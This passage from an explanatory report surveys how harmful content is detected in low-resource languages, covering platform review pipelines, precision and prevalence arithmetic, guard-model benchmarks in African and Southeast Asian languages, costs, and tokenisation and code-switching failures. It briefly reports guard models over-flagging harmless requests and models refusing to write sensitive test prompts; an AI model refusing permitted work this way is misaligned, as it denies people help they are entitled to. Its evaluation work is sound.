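# Overseeing AI-generated content in low-resource languages

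## What counts as a low-resource language, and how is content overseen?

Content oversight means finding harmful or false material online and deciding what to do about it. Social media platforms, the companies behind AI chatbots and independent fact-checking organisations all do this. They rely on classifiers, which are models that assign content to a category (such as hateful or not hateful) or give it a score, and on people who can read the language. Both are plentiful for English but scarce for most of the world's languages, including some with tens of millions of speakers. Meanwhile, AI models can now produce text, speech and images in many of these languages at low cost.

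### Speakers and resources

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or language technology, regardless of how many people speak it. Labelled data means examples that people have marked, for instance as hateful or harmless, so that a classifier can learn from them. A major language, such as English or Spanish, has plenty of text and well-developed tools.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists Hausa, a West African language, with 77 million speakers and 630 megabytes of text in MADLAD, a large collection of web pages. Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, has 57 million speakers and 509 megabytes. Both have eight or nine bytes per speaker, about enough for one word. Shona has a quarter as many speakers as Yoruba but slightly more text. Hausa is used on fewer than 0.1% of websites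 whose language is known (W3Techs, *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains*, 2026), while English was used on 49.6% in February 2026 (W3Techs, *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026).

A low-resource language may lack more than text. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) examines how 150 research papers use the term. Some researchers meant a shortage of data, others a shortage of linguists, computing power or basic software, and others the exclusion of a language from schools and government. One of the papers describes Quechua as a language of millions that still lacks what high-performance systems need. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) puts the number of Quechua speakers in the Andes at 8 million. Another of the 150 papers, on Amharic, cites a lack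 of well-annotated datasets, computing resources and expert researchers.

The number of people who speak a language only partly predicts how well resourced it is. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, language models, benchmarks (standard tests for models) and translated text, and on their grammars and dictionaries. The rank correlation between speakers and score was 0.456, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nearly 74% of languages score below 10. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their small populations would suggest, which the paper attributes to institutional and community effort. Malay, with some 250 million speakers on the count it used, scores only 24, largely because dataset builders label material from the group of closely related Malay varieties as Indonesian.

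The measures also disagree. MADLAD holds almost four times as much Swahili as Hausa, but the collection described in *The African Languages Lab* (2025) has 1.54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hausa, 0.70 billion of Swahili and 2.94 billion of Amharic. Bengali is a mid-resource language in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) but a lower-resource one in Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023). Massoud and Ahmadi found that researchers have applied the label to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with more than a billion. It is probably best to treat low-resource status as a matter of degree, and to be wary of applying a result from one language to another just because both carry the label. For example, a finding about Swahili is weak evidence about Wolof, for which MADLAD holds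 five megabytes.

Only 210 of the 8,168 languages in the index appear in any of the nine benchmarks that Massoud and Ahmadi consulted. A developer can list any of the other languages as supported, and people outside the company have no ready way to check.

### The route of a post

Suppose someone in northern Nigeria publishes a Facebook post in Hausa calling for an attack on a neighbouring village. *How We Review Content* (2020), published by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes in general terms what happens next. Software checks the post against the company's rules when it goes up. If the software rates a violation as almost certain, it may remove the post at once. A lower rating sends the post to a queue for people to read. If the software classifies the post as harmless, the post stays up.

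Readers can then report the content, but a person may not review it. If Meta's software can analyse the reported item, the company lets the software act, or take no action, without human review. Meta says this is because reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or plainly permitted posts.

Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software routes queued posts to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise. The software also triages posts, ranking them by the severity of the possible harm, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. A system can measure speed of spread without understanding the text, but a weak Hausa classifier can fail to catch a post, or later rank it so low that no Hausa-speaking reviewer gets to it. The second effect is an inference from the design; Meta does not explain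 how well the ranking works in each language.

A reviewer removes the post or leaves it up, and Meta uses the decision to train its software further. When people review few posts in a language, the software gets few new examples in it. This is one of several reasons classifiers for such languages stay weak.

If the reviewer removes the post, its author can appeal, and Meta restores posts it decides it removed wrongly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts both appeals and restorations. These appeals correct only wrongful removals. When the software misses a harmful post, its author has no reason to appeal, so finding it depends on readers who know how to report it and bother to do so. The human share of this work is also shrinking. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wants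 AI to take over more than 90% of review work for some content formats by the end of the year.

Fact-checkers assess whether a claim is true, and a false claim about a herbal cure, for example, may break no rule. According to Meta's *Promoting Safety and Expression*, posts that break no rule but that independent fact-checkers rate as false stay on the platform. Meta shows them to fewer people and attaches context. This depends on a fact-checker who reads the language finding the claim and having time to investigate it. Meta has been changing this part of the system since it announced a new policy in January 2025. Its report under the European Union's disinformation code, updated in June (Meta, 2026), refers to the deployment of Community Notes, which lets users supply the context themselves. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has agreed to give an opinion on expanding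 Community Notes worldwide, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Posts and chatbot prompts

Developers build a second kind of classifier, called a guard model, to check whether requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, are safe. It screens one user's exchange with a chatbot and typically errs by refusing a harmless question or letting a dangerous answer through, whereas a platform classifier typically deletes a legitimate post or leaves up incitement that thousands of people read.

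Azime and colleagues built their test of guard models in ten African languages from pairs of requests on the same topic, one safe and one unsafe. One scenario concerns fake charities that prey on refugees in Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. A good guard model has to allow a user to ask in Swahili how to register a charity there, but block a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency.

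Such a test provides only limited evidence about platforms. An AI model wrote the prompts in English, translation software put them into the African languages and native speakers corrected them, so they are tidier than most posts, which contain slang, spelling variants and code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or sentence). The chatbot also acts as a safeguard, because it can refuse requests that the guard model lets through. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model gave no harmful help only because its answer in an African language was too garbled to be useful. Platforms have no equivalent to this. Results for one guard model do not reliably apply to others. In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless requests.

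There is still some reason to read the two literatures together. Platforms used to train a separate classifier for each language and type of harm, as Nicholas and Bhatia recount, but many have since moved to general multilingual language models, the same sort of technology that many guard models use. If such a model handles Oromo poorly, both platform moderation and guard models will probably suffer, though researchers have to measure the effect on each separately.

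### Counting errors

A classifier can flag harmless posts or miss harmful ones, and most of the usual measures are ways of weighing one mistake against the other. The table shows the results of one hypothetical classifier on two hypothetical sets of 100,000 posts each, which differ only in the number of harmful posts. In both sets, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and misses 10% of harmful ones.

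| | Rare harm: 200 harmful posts | Balanced test: 50,000 harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 180 | 45,000 |
| Harmful and missed | 20 | 5,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 998 | 500 |
| Harmless and left alone | 98,802 | 49,500 |
| Precision | 15% | 99% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, here 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag, here 10%, and recall is the share that it does flag, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. In the left-hand column, that is 180 out of 1,178, so about five out of six flags are false alarms, even though the classifier correctly leaves 99% of harmless posts unflagged.

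The reason is prevalence, the share of all content that is harmful. With 99,800 harmless posts and 200 harmful ones, even a small error rate on the first group produces more flags than a good detection rate on the second. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is low if either one is low, so it falls along with precision. Some authors, including Azime and colleagues, instead report a weighted F1, which averages the separate F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes in proportion to class size. For the left-hand column, weighted F1 is 0.99, while macro-F1, which counts the two classes equally, is 0.63. All three scores describe the same 100,000 decisions, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which variant it is.

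These measures assume a fixed cut-off score above which the classifier flags a post. A lower cut-off catches more harmful posts but also produces more false alarms. AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. That makes it a natural measure for triage. But like the false positive rate, it does not depend on prevalence, so a queue can have a high AUC even when most posts near the top are harmless.

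The imaginary 0.2% is realistic. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook and 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity. Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) explains that prevalence is the likelihood that people see violating content, so it reflects views rather than the share of posts. Measuring it also depends on people labelling samples. Instagram's figure for nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta attributed the change to better reviewer training and new workflows, which had altered the labels. A company without competent labellers in a language cannot know the prevalence in that language either.

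Meta also reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. To reach 90% in the left-hand column, the imaginary classifier could flag no more than about one harmless post in 5,000. The comparison is loose, because Meta's figure covers its software and reviewers together, across many kinds of violation. For an earlier quarter, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is compatible with an error in about every tenth removal, because it divides the mistakes by everything users posted, hundreds of billions of items, rather than by the number of removals. Both figures are global, so if one language accounted for 0.5% of removals and half of those were wrong, worldwide precision would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

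### Volume against capacity

Suppose the 100,000 posts in the left-hand column are one day's output in some language, and its reviewers can read 1,200 posts a day, just enough to keep up with the 1,178 flags. Then the daily output grows by 100,000 harmless machine-written posts. If the classifier wrongly flags these at the same rate as other harmless posts, it raises 1,000 more false alarms a day. Precision drops to 8%, although the number of harmful posts has not changed, and the reviewers get through little more than half of the queue.

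Oversight capacity in a language is the amount of content that classifiers, reviewers and fact-checkers can judge correctly in a given time. The central question is whether the supply of content in that language grows faster than this capacity. AI lowers the cost of producing content, but it might also lower the cost of judging it. In March, Meta (2026) announced AI enforcement systems for languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and said these systems can increase capacity in any language as needed.

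If AI systems can moderate content correctly, its volume may be less of a threat to small languages than the arithmetic suggests. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays accounts from Meta employees, who told the Guardian that the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The systems could still perform poorly in Hausa or Quechua despite that average.

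## How much worse are automated classifiers outside the major languages?

Researchers outside the social media companies have built tests for individual languages, but they mostly run them on models that anyone can download or buy access to, not on the systems Facebook or TikTok use internally.

How much worse classifiers perform depends heavily on the model. In ten African languages, nearly half of the guard models in one test did little better than chance at telling dangerous chatbot requests from harmless ones. Most of the closed general-purpose models in the same test did well. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, follow instructions of all kinds. Closed models are available only through their developers and can't be downloaded.

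### Harmful requests in ten African languages

The AfriGuard test by Azime and colleagues covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Every scenario, such as the charity fraud in Goma, comes with two safe requests and two unsafe ones. All four share a topic, so a classifier cannot score well by flagging every mention of refugees. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 98.8% of them. The same prompts exist in English, so the difference between a classifier's score in English and its score in another language measures the language gap.

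The researchers tested guard models from five families: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard, DynaGuard and WildGuard. Scores here are weighted F1, out of 100. About half of the prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would score around 50, and calling every prompt safe would score around 33. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or less in the African languages. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma averaged 53.1, and the larger 27-billion-parameter version did worse.

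Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally did well in both English and the African languages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, with a gap of about 15 points. The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained further on African-language text, which averaged 90.6. It is no larger than the ShieldGemma model that scored 53.1, so size does not explain the difference.

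Models that were better at recognising unsafe requests often had larger gaps between languages. This is partly because a guard model that scores near 50 in English has little room to score lower in other languages.

An F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Llama Guard tends to miss harmful content, while ShieldGemma tends to over-flag. A developer who switched from Llama Guard to ShieldGemma might stop helping some fraudsters in Hausa but start turning away people who want to register a charity. The closed models made far fewer mistakes of both kinds. The weaker open general-purpose models mostly over-flagged.

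All the models did much worse when they had to identify the type of harm from ten categories. Averaged over the categories, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 scored 54 in the African languages, and no guard model scored above 33. Claude Opus 5 reached 85 on intellectual property, but no model got above 17 on "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal.

The low scores probably reflect the categories more than the languages. Sunflower, a model adapted to African languages, scored 55 in those languages and only 58 in English. Annotators had to pick one category per prompt, and a request for deceptive political messages could reasonably fit either ethical risk or political manipulation. The guard models also have their own lists of harms, which do not match these ten categories.

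The safe/unsafe test is probably easier than real use. The researchers had xAI's Grok 3 write the scenarios and prompts, partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics. They asked it for benign safe prompts and "highly dangerous or illegal" unsafe ones, which leaves out most of the ambiguous requests in between. The near-unanimous labels are consistent with the prompts being easy to classify, although the researchers also asked annotators to recheck their work in languages where agreement was low.

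Translation may also have affected the scores. The Swahili version of the Goma phishing request still contains "UNHCR", "crypto" and "Binance", which help even a classifier that handles Swahili badly. Clumsy phrasing that remained after the native speakers' corrections could instead make prompts harder to classify. The measured gap could therefore be too small or too large, and finding out which would require prompts written by people in Swahili from the start.

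### Conversations judged against local rules

A second test, *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), starts from questions that people wrote. In a Google-led project, 155 experts, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote difficult queries about six African countries. One concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one. The classifier has to tell which conversations break the rules.

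The researchers ran this test three ways: entirely in English, with English rules and an African-language conversation, and entirely in the African language. The ten African languages were Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The table gives F1 scores for ten of the 15 models. Guards with fixed categories use built-in definitions of harm, while the others can take new rules in their instructions.

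| Model | Type | All English | English rules, African-language conversation | All African-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Guard, fixed categories | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Guard, adjustable rules | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
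| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard, adjustable rules | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard, adjustable rules | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | General-purpose | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The middle setting is probably closest to what a global company would do, since it could write its rules once in English and apply them everywhere. The seven general-purpose models averaged 97 in English, 80 in this setting, and 73 with everything in the African language. All seven are open models, so the test doesn't show whether closed models lose as much.

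Abdullahi and colleagues' figures do not quite support their conclusion that general-purpose models consistently beat specialised guards that accept new rules. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, one such guard, beat six of the seven general-purpose models in both African-language settings. Both 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss models did worse than their 20-billion-parameter counterparts when everything was in the African language, although Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that larger models cope better with these languages. The poor scores of the fixed-category guards are also hard to interpret, because these models do not use the rules they are scored against, which may explain why some do badly even in English.

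In the fully African-language setting, selected models misjudged 24% of Swahili conversations, 32% of Zulu, 42% of Luganda and 44% of Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is very uncertain because the test has only 39 items.

Translation is the main weakness here too. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and the researchers used an automatic quality score to decide which to keep. Native speakers of four languages checked 20 samples each to set the cut-off, which the researchers applied to all the languages. It removed about three-quarters of the Igbo items and everything in an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The remaining items are those that software could translate well. Some of the loss in the fully African-language setting may also come from flawed translations of the rules.

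### Hate speech

Hate-speech classifiers are tested on posts about people, and the difficulty is often in deciding whether an insult targets a protected group. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) used real tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages: Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Native speakers labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive (offensive but not hateful) or neutral.

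Here a small specialised model beat a large general one. The researchers fine-tuned several language models built for African languages, training them further on the labelled tweets, and the best averaged an F1 of 78. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 63 with instructions alone and 72 with 20 labelled examples added. Google's open Gemma 2 27B averaged 37 without examples and 59 with them. Random guessing among three categories would score about 33, so these scores are not comparable with AfriGuard's.

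Training in the language seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is specialised. This could explain why this result seems to contradict AfriGuard, where general-purpose models beat specialised guards. The winning classifier in AfriHate was trained on thousands of labelled tweets in these languages, while the guard models in AfriGuard were trained mostly on other languages. A small guard that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data was also competitive with much larger models.

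Scores differed widely between the African languages. The fine-tuned model scored 91 in Swahili and 63 in Algerian Arabic. In Hausa it scored 82, while GPT-4o, given 20 examples, scored 58.

A classifier with a decent overall score can also barely work for its main purpose, detecting hate speech. The fine-tuned model scored 74 overall in Yoruba, but its F1 for hateful tweets was 12, compared with 53 for GPT-4o. The Yoruba data contained only about 150 hateful tweets, but that scarcity can't fully explain the low score, because the Zulu data had about as few and the same model scored 80 on them.

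AfriHate has no English comparison, so it cannot show how much worse these classifiers are than English ones. Its tweets are also unrepresentative of ordinary traffic because the researchers searched for ones with hateful and abusive keywords. About 45% of the Amharic tweets in the final set are hateful, so precision on a real platform would be far lower. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data for automated removal. Even native speakers often disagreed about the labels, and agreement for Somali and Tigrinya was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

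*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of short test sentences in four Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers started from 655 English templates per language, covering 22 kinds of case, such as threats, slurs, and sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Translators edited machine translations of the templates, and the researchers inserted the names of local groups. They kept 13,579 sentences whose labels three native speakers agreed on. They ran 12 general-purpose models on these sentences and on a sister test that includes Mandarin. The table shows F1 scores for five of the models, without extra training, and the average for all 12.

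| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, closed) | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini (Google, closed) | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| Qwen (Alibaba, open) | 73.9 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 73.1 |
| Pangea (open) | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 74.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 70.2 |

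The choice of model made more difference than the language. In Tagalog, the best and worst models were 29 points apart, while o3's scores in the four Southeast Asian languages differed by only 9 points. The weaker models' scores also dropped most in Tagalog, so an operator who can only run a small open model faces a larger gap between languages than one who can pay for o3.

The models caught most direct threats and slurs. They did worst on sentences that quote or refer to hateful statements in order to condemn them, and they often flagged sentences that negate a hateful statement. A classifier with this weakness could remove posts by people arguing against hate. The models tended to do better on hatred based on religion or ethnicity than on hatred of disabled people or people with HIV.

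These clean, mostly monolingual sentences are easier in some ways than real posts. Ng and colleagues left systematic tests of code-switching for future work, even though Tagalog speakers often mix in English online. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, concludes that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, on real tweets in every language it covered, full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech.

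### Where the gap is small or reversed

The closed models' results in AfriGuard are the best evidence against a large, universal gap. The guard models' scores generally fell sharply from English to the African languages, but most of the closed models lost little. If a platform used one of these closed models to screen clear-cut requests in Swahili or Zulu, the language might no longer be the main source of error. The hate-speech results are less encouraging, but they come from GPT-4o and o3, which predate the closed models in AfriGuard, so they probably understate what current models can do.

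Some models did better outside English, but that doesn't always mean they work well there. PolyGuard scored 61 in UbuntuGuard's African languages and 58 in English, where it also missed the largest share of violations. On AfriGuard, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B did slightly better in African languages than in English, where it scored only 42. A model that is poor in both languages can have a small gap, so a developer who wants to protect Hausa speakers should look at the Hausa score before the gap.

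The Southeast Asian results also show that scores were not always higher in languages with more resources. The 12 models averaged 70 in Mandarin, a major language, compared with 78 in Vietnamese and 74 in Indonesian. This is weak evidence that the models classify Mandarin less well, though, because the Mandarin test includes disguised spellings that the Vietnamese and Indonesian tests lack.

Early studies found that chatbots' own refusals were weaker in low-resource languages, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found no uniform decline across 61 model configurations.

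A classifier can also score well on a multilingual test that leaves out the languages in question. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with only 0.8 billion parameters that scored 86.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, a translated multilingual test. But Abdullahi and colleagues list the PolyGuard data as containing no African languages.

Many languages have no classifier scores. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a guard model for eight Southeast Asian languages but leaves out Khmer, Lao and more than 700 other languages and dialects of the region, citing the absence of benchmarks. The published results therefore come from languages with researchers, annotators and at least usable translation software. Classifiers probably perform worse on average in the untested languages, but this is an inference.

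### What the better models cost

If the strongest models narrow the gap, a platform could use them for every post, but whether it can afford this depends on the type of content.

For text, the cheapest option is a small guard model on rented hardware. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured PolyGuard at 4.9 milliseconds per prompt, in batches of 512, on a chip that rents for $1.50 an hour, which comes to about $2 per million prompts. General-purpose models cost more. In *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), classifying a million 1,000-byte messages would have cost about $35 with the open Gemma 3 27B, $690 with GPT-4.1 and $4,450 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

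If a platform received a billion text posts a quarter in low-resource languages, classifying them all at those 2025 prices would cost about $690,000 with GPT-4.1 or about $4.5 million with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that handles hundreds of billions of items a quarter could almost certainly afford this, though it might not want to pay it in countries where it earns little from advertising. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason for using a poor text classifier in Hausa.

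Speed also matters if the platform wants to check a post before anyone can read it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 6.6 seconds per message, and GPT-4.1 took 0.6.

Developers can cut costs by using mid-sized models. *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, found that the most capable models tended to score highest but could be too expensive and slow for real-time use. It suggests leaving most routine content to cheaper models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which tested models on finding videos unsuitable for advertisers, found that all of them cost much less than human reviewers, and that compact models were cheaper still with no loss of accuracy.

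These savings may not carry over to low-resource languages. In AfriHate, Gemma 2 27B was 13 points behind GPT-4o even with 20 examples, and in AfriGuard the gap between languages in identifying the type of harm was widest among guard models and smaller open models. The cheapest model that works in English could therefore fail in Oromo.

Video is more expensive to classify. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes it as "prohibitively expensive" to run large models that process images and text on all of a major platform's traffic, which includes hundreds of millions of new videos a day. Its system uses a light model to discard low-risk videos and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger model. If the light model handles spoken Oromo badly, it can discard a video calling for violence that the stronger model might have caught.

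A platform could avoid this by sending every video in a poorly served language straight to the stronger model. The extra cost would be modest if these languages make up a small share of uploads. But the platform would first have to identify the language, and Muhammad and colleagues found existing language identification tools so unreliable on African social media posts that they built their own.

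## Why do classifiers fail in these languages?

Classifiers learn from examples, and many of their errors in Hausa or Quechua occur because they have seen too few. Some errors would remain even with a much larger dataset, because software can still split words badly and annotators who misunderstand a post still give it the wrong label.

### Too little text, too few labels

Most current classifiers learn in two stages. A language model first learns from ordinary text which words tend to occur together, then learns from labelled examples which posts people consider harmful. A language may have too little text for the first stage or too few labelled examples for the second.

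The available text may differ from what people write on social media. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 experts who build language tools or harmful-content classifiers, mostly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (spoken in North Africa) and Quechua. Twelve worked in academia and four on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Quechua researchers complained that companies rely on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which contain few of the insults people use on Facebook.

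Hateful language also changes. A Tanzanian professor recalled that people used the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election. By the 2022 election, they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), a phrase from a popular song. A classifier trained on posts from the first election would not have learned to flag the second phrase.

A language's labelled data can have no examples of a whole type of harm. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found no self-harm labels for Hausa, even in translated or synthetic data. Swahili had only examples adapted from other languages, while French had some from native speakers. A Hausa classifier would have to rely on what it learned about self-harm in other languages. The gaps depended partly on which harms local researchers had chosen to work on, not just on how much data each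 language had.

Finding people to label posts is also harder. Muhammad and colleagues could not use the usual crowdsourcing sites, which lack annotators for African languages, so they recruited and trained native speakers themselves.

### Words in fragments

Before a language model processes a post, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The most common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common English words become one token, while words rare in the tokeniser's training text stay in pieces. With one tokeniser, *The African Language Tax* (2026) counted 1.22 tokens per word in English and a median of 2.29 in African languages. Most tokenisers used six to ten tokens per word for Amharic and Tigrinya.

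Tokenisers also split words without regard to meaning. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). If a tokeniser splits it elsewhere, the pieces give the model little information about other words with the same root. Some classifiers also use stemming, which reduces words to their roots before training. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that stemmers wrongly reduce a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout", and the classifier then ignores the word.

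More text does not always fix this. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, traced one fault to a rule that many tokenisers inherited from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali writes most vowels as marks attached to consonants, and the Unicode standard does not class these marks as letters. The rule therefore cuts the word at every mark, and the tokeniser cannot merge pieces across a cut.

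When the researchers raised the Nepali share of the tokeniser's training text from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. Changing the tokeniser's letters-only rule to include vowel signs lowered the number from 4.78 to 1.58 in Nepali and from 6.85 to 1.77 in Tamil. GPT-4o's tokeniser already includes vowel signs in its rule. But among the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 63% of those the researchers could classify still had the letters-only rule.

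Fragmentation is probably a contributing cause rather than the main one. In small test models, the repair cut tokens per word by two-thirds but improved the prediction of Nepali text by only about 4%. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to exam questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though only 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Languages with more fragmentation also tend to have less training text, and the study could not separate the two effects. GPT-4o classified Hausa hate speech poorly even though Hausa needs only 1.35 times as many tokens as English, the lowest ratio among the African languages measured.

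Some interviewees wanted tokenisers that split words at meaningful boundaries, and a Quechua linguist reported large gains from one. The evidence elsewhere is mixed. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) points out that such tokenisers also split text into smaller pieces. In its tests on Amharic and Hausa, smaller pieces helped in some cases and hurt in others, so simply comparing two tokenisers cannot show that the linguistic boundaries caused a gain.

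### Second scripts, dialects and mixed languages

Many people write their language in a form that is missing from the training data. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that about 64% of the Tigrinya YouTube comments it collected contained Latin letters, in spellings people had improvised. A classifier trained on text in Tigrinya's own script may never have seen these spellings.

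Tokenisers sometimes split romanised text into more pieces than text in its native script. In a tokeniser built for Indian languages, Tamil takes 2.3 tokens per word in its own script and 6.0 in Latin letters, according to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). But fragmentation cannot be the whole problem. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) found that models did worse on Bangla dialects when the text was romanised, although most of the models needed fewer tokens for the romanised text. Converting the text back by rule recovered almost none of the loss. Only 2–14% of the converted texts matched the originals exactly, because romanisation had erased spelling distinctions.

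*Script Gap* (2025) compared identical health messages in several Indian languages and found that scores averaged 5.4 points lower for the romanised versions. Bigger models may not help, since *Script Sensitivity* (2026) found almost no relationship between model size and performance on Sinhala in either script.

Urdu may be an exception. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) had five language models classify Urdu posts and then English translations of the same posts. The label changed least often between post and translation when the post was written in Latin letters. But these romanised posts all came from one dataset, and a model can give a post and its translation the same wrong label, so this is weak evidence that romanised Urdu is easier to moderate.

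Dialects and code-switching cause problems even before classification. Interviewees said that language identification tools mistake romanised or mixed posts for English and confuse Tamil-English with Kannada-English. A platform may then send these posts to the wrong classifier or reviewer. One practitioner's company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand.

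Even if a post reaches a suitable classifier, the mixture of languages can confuse it. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) gives the example "Hawa watu are destroying everything", in which *hawa watu* is Swahili for "these people". Tokenisers break such posts into pieces the model does not recognise, and the model misses that the sentence is about a group. Some people exploit this. Fulcrum's *When AI Becomes Less Intelligent Beyond the English-speaking World* describes a Facebook job advertisement for an illicit business, written in a mixture of Thai, English and symbols that Thai readers understood easily but filters missed.

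### The same posts in English and Tamil-English

The clearest evidence on code-switching comes from *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026). The researchers made Tamil-English versions of 3,017 labelled English texts, keeping the meaning as close as possible. They used the same hateful or harmless labels, model and cut-off scores for both versions.

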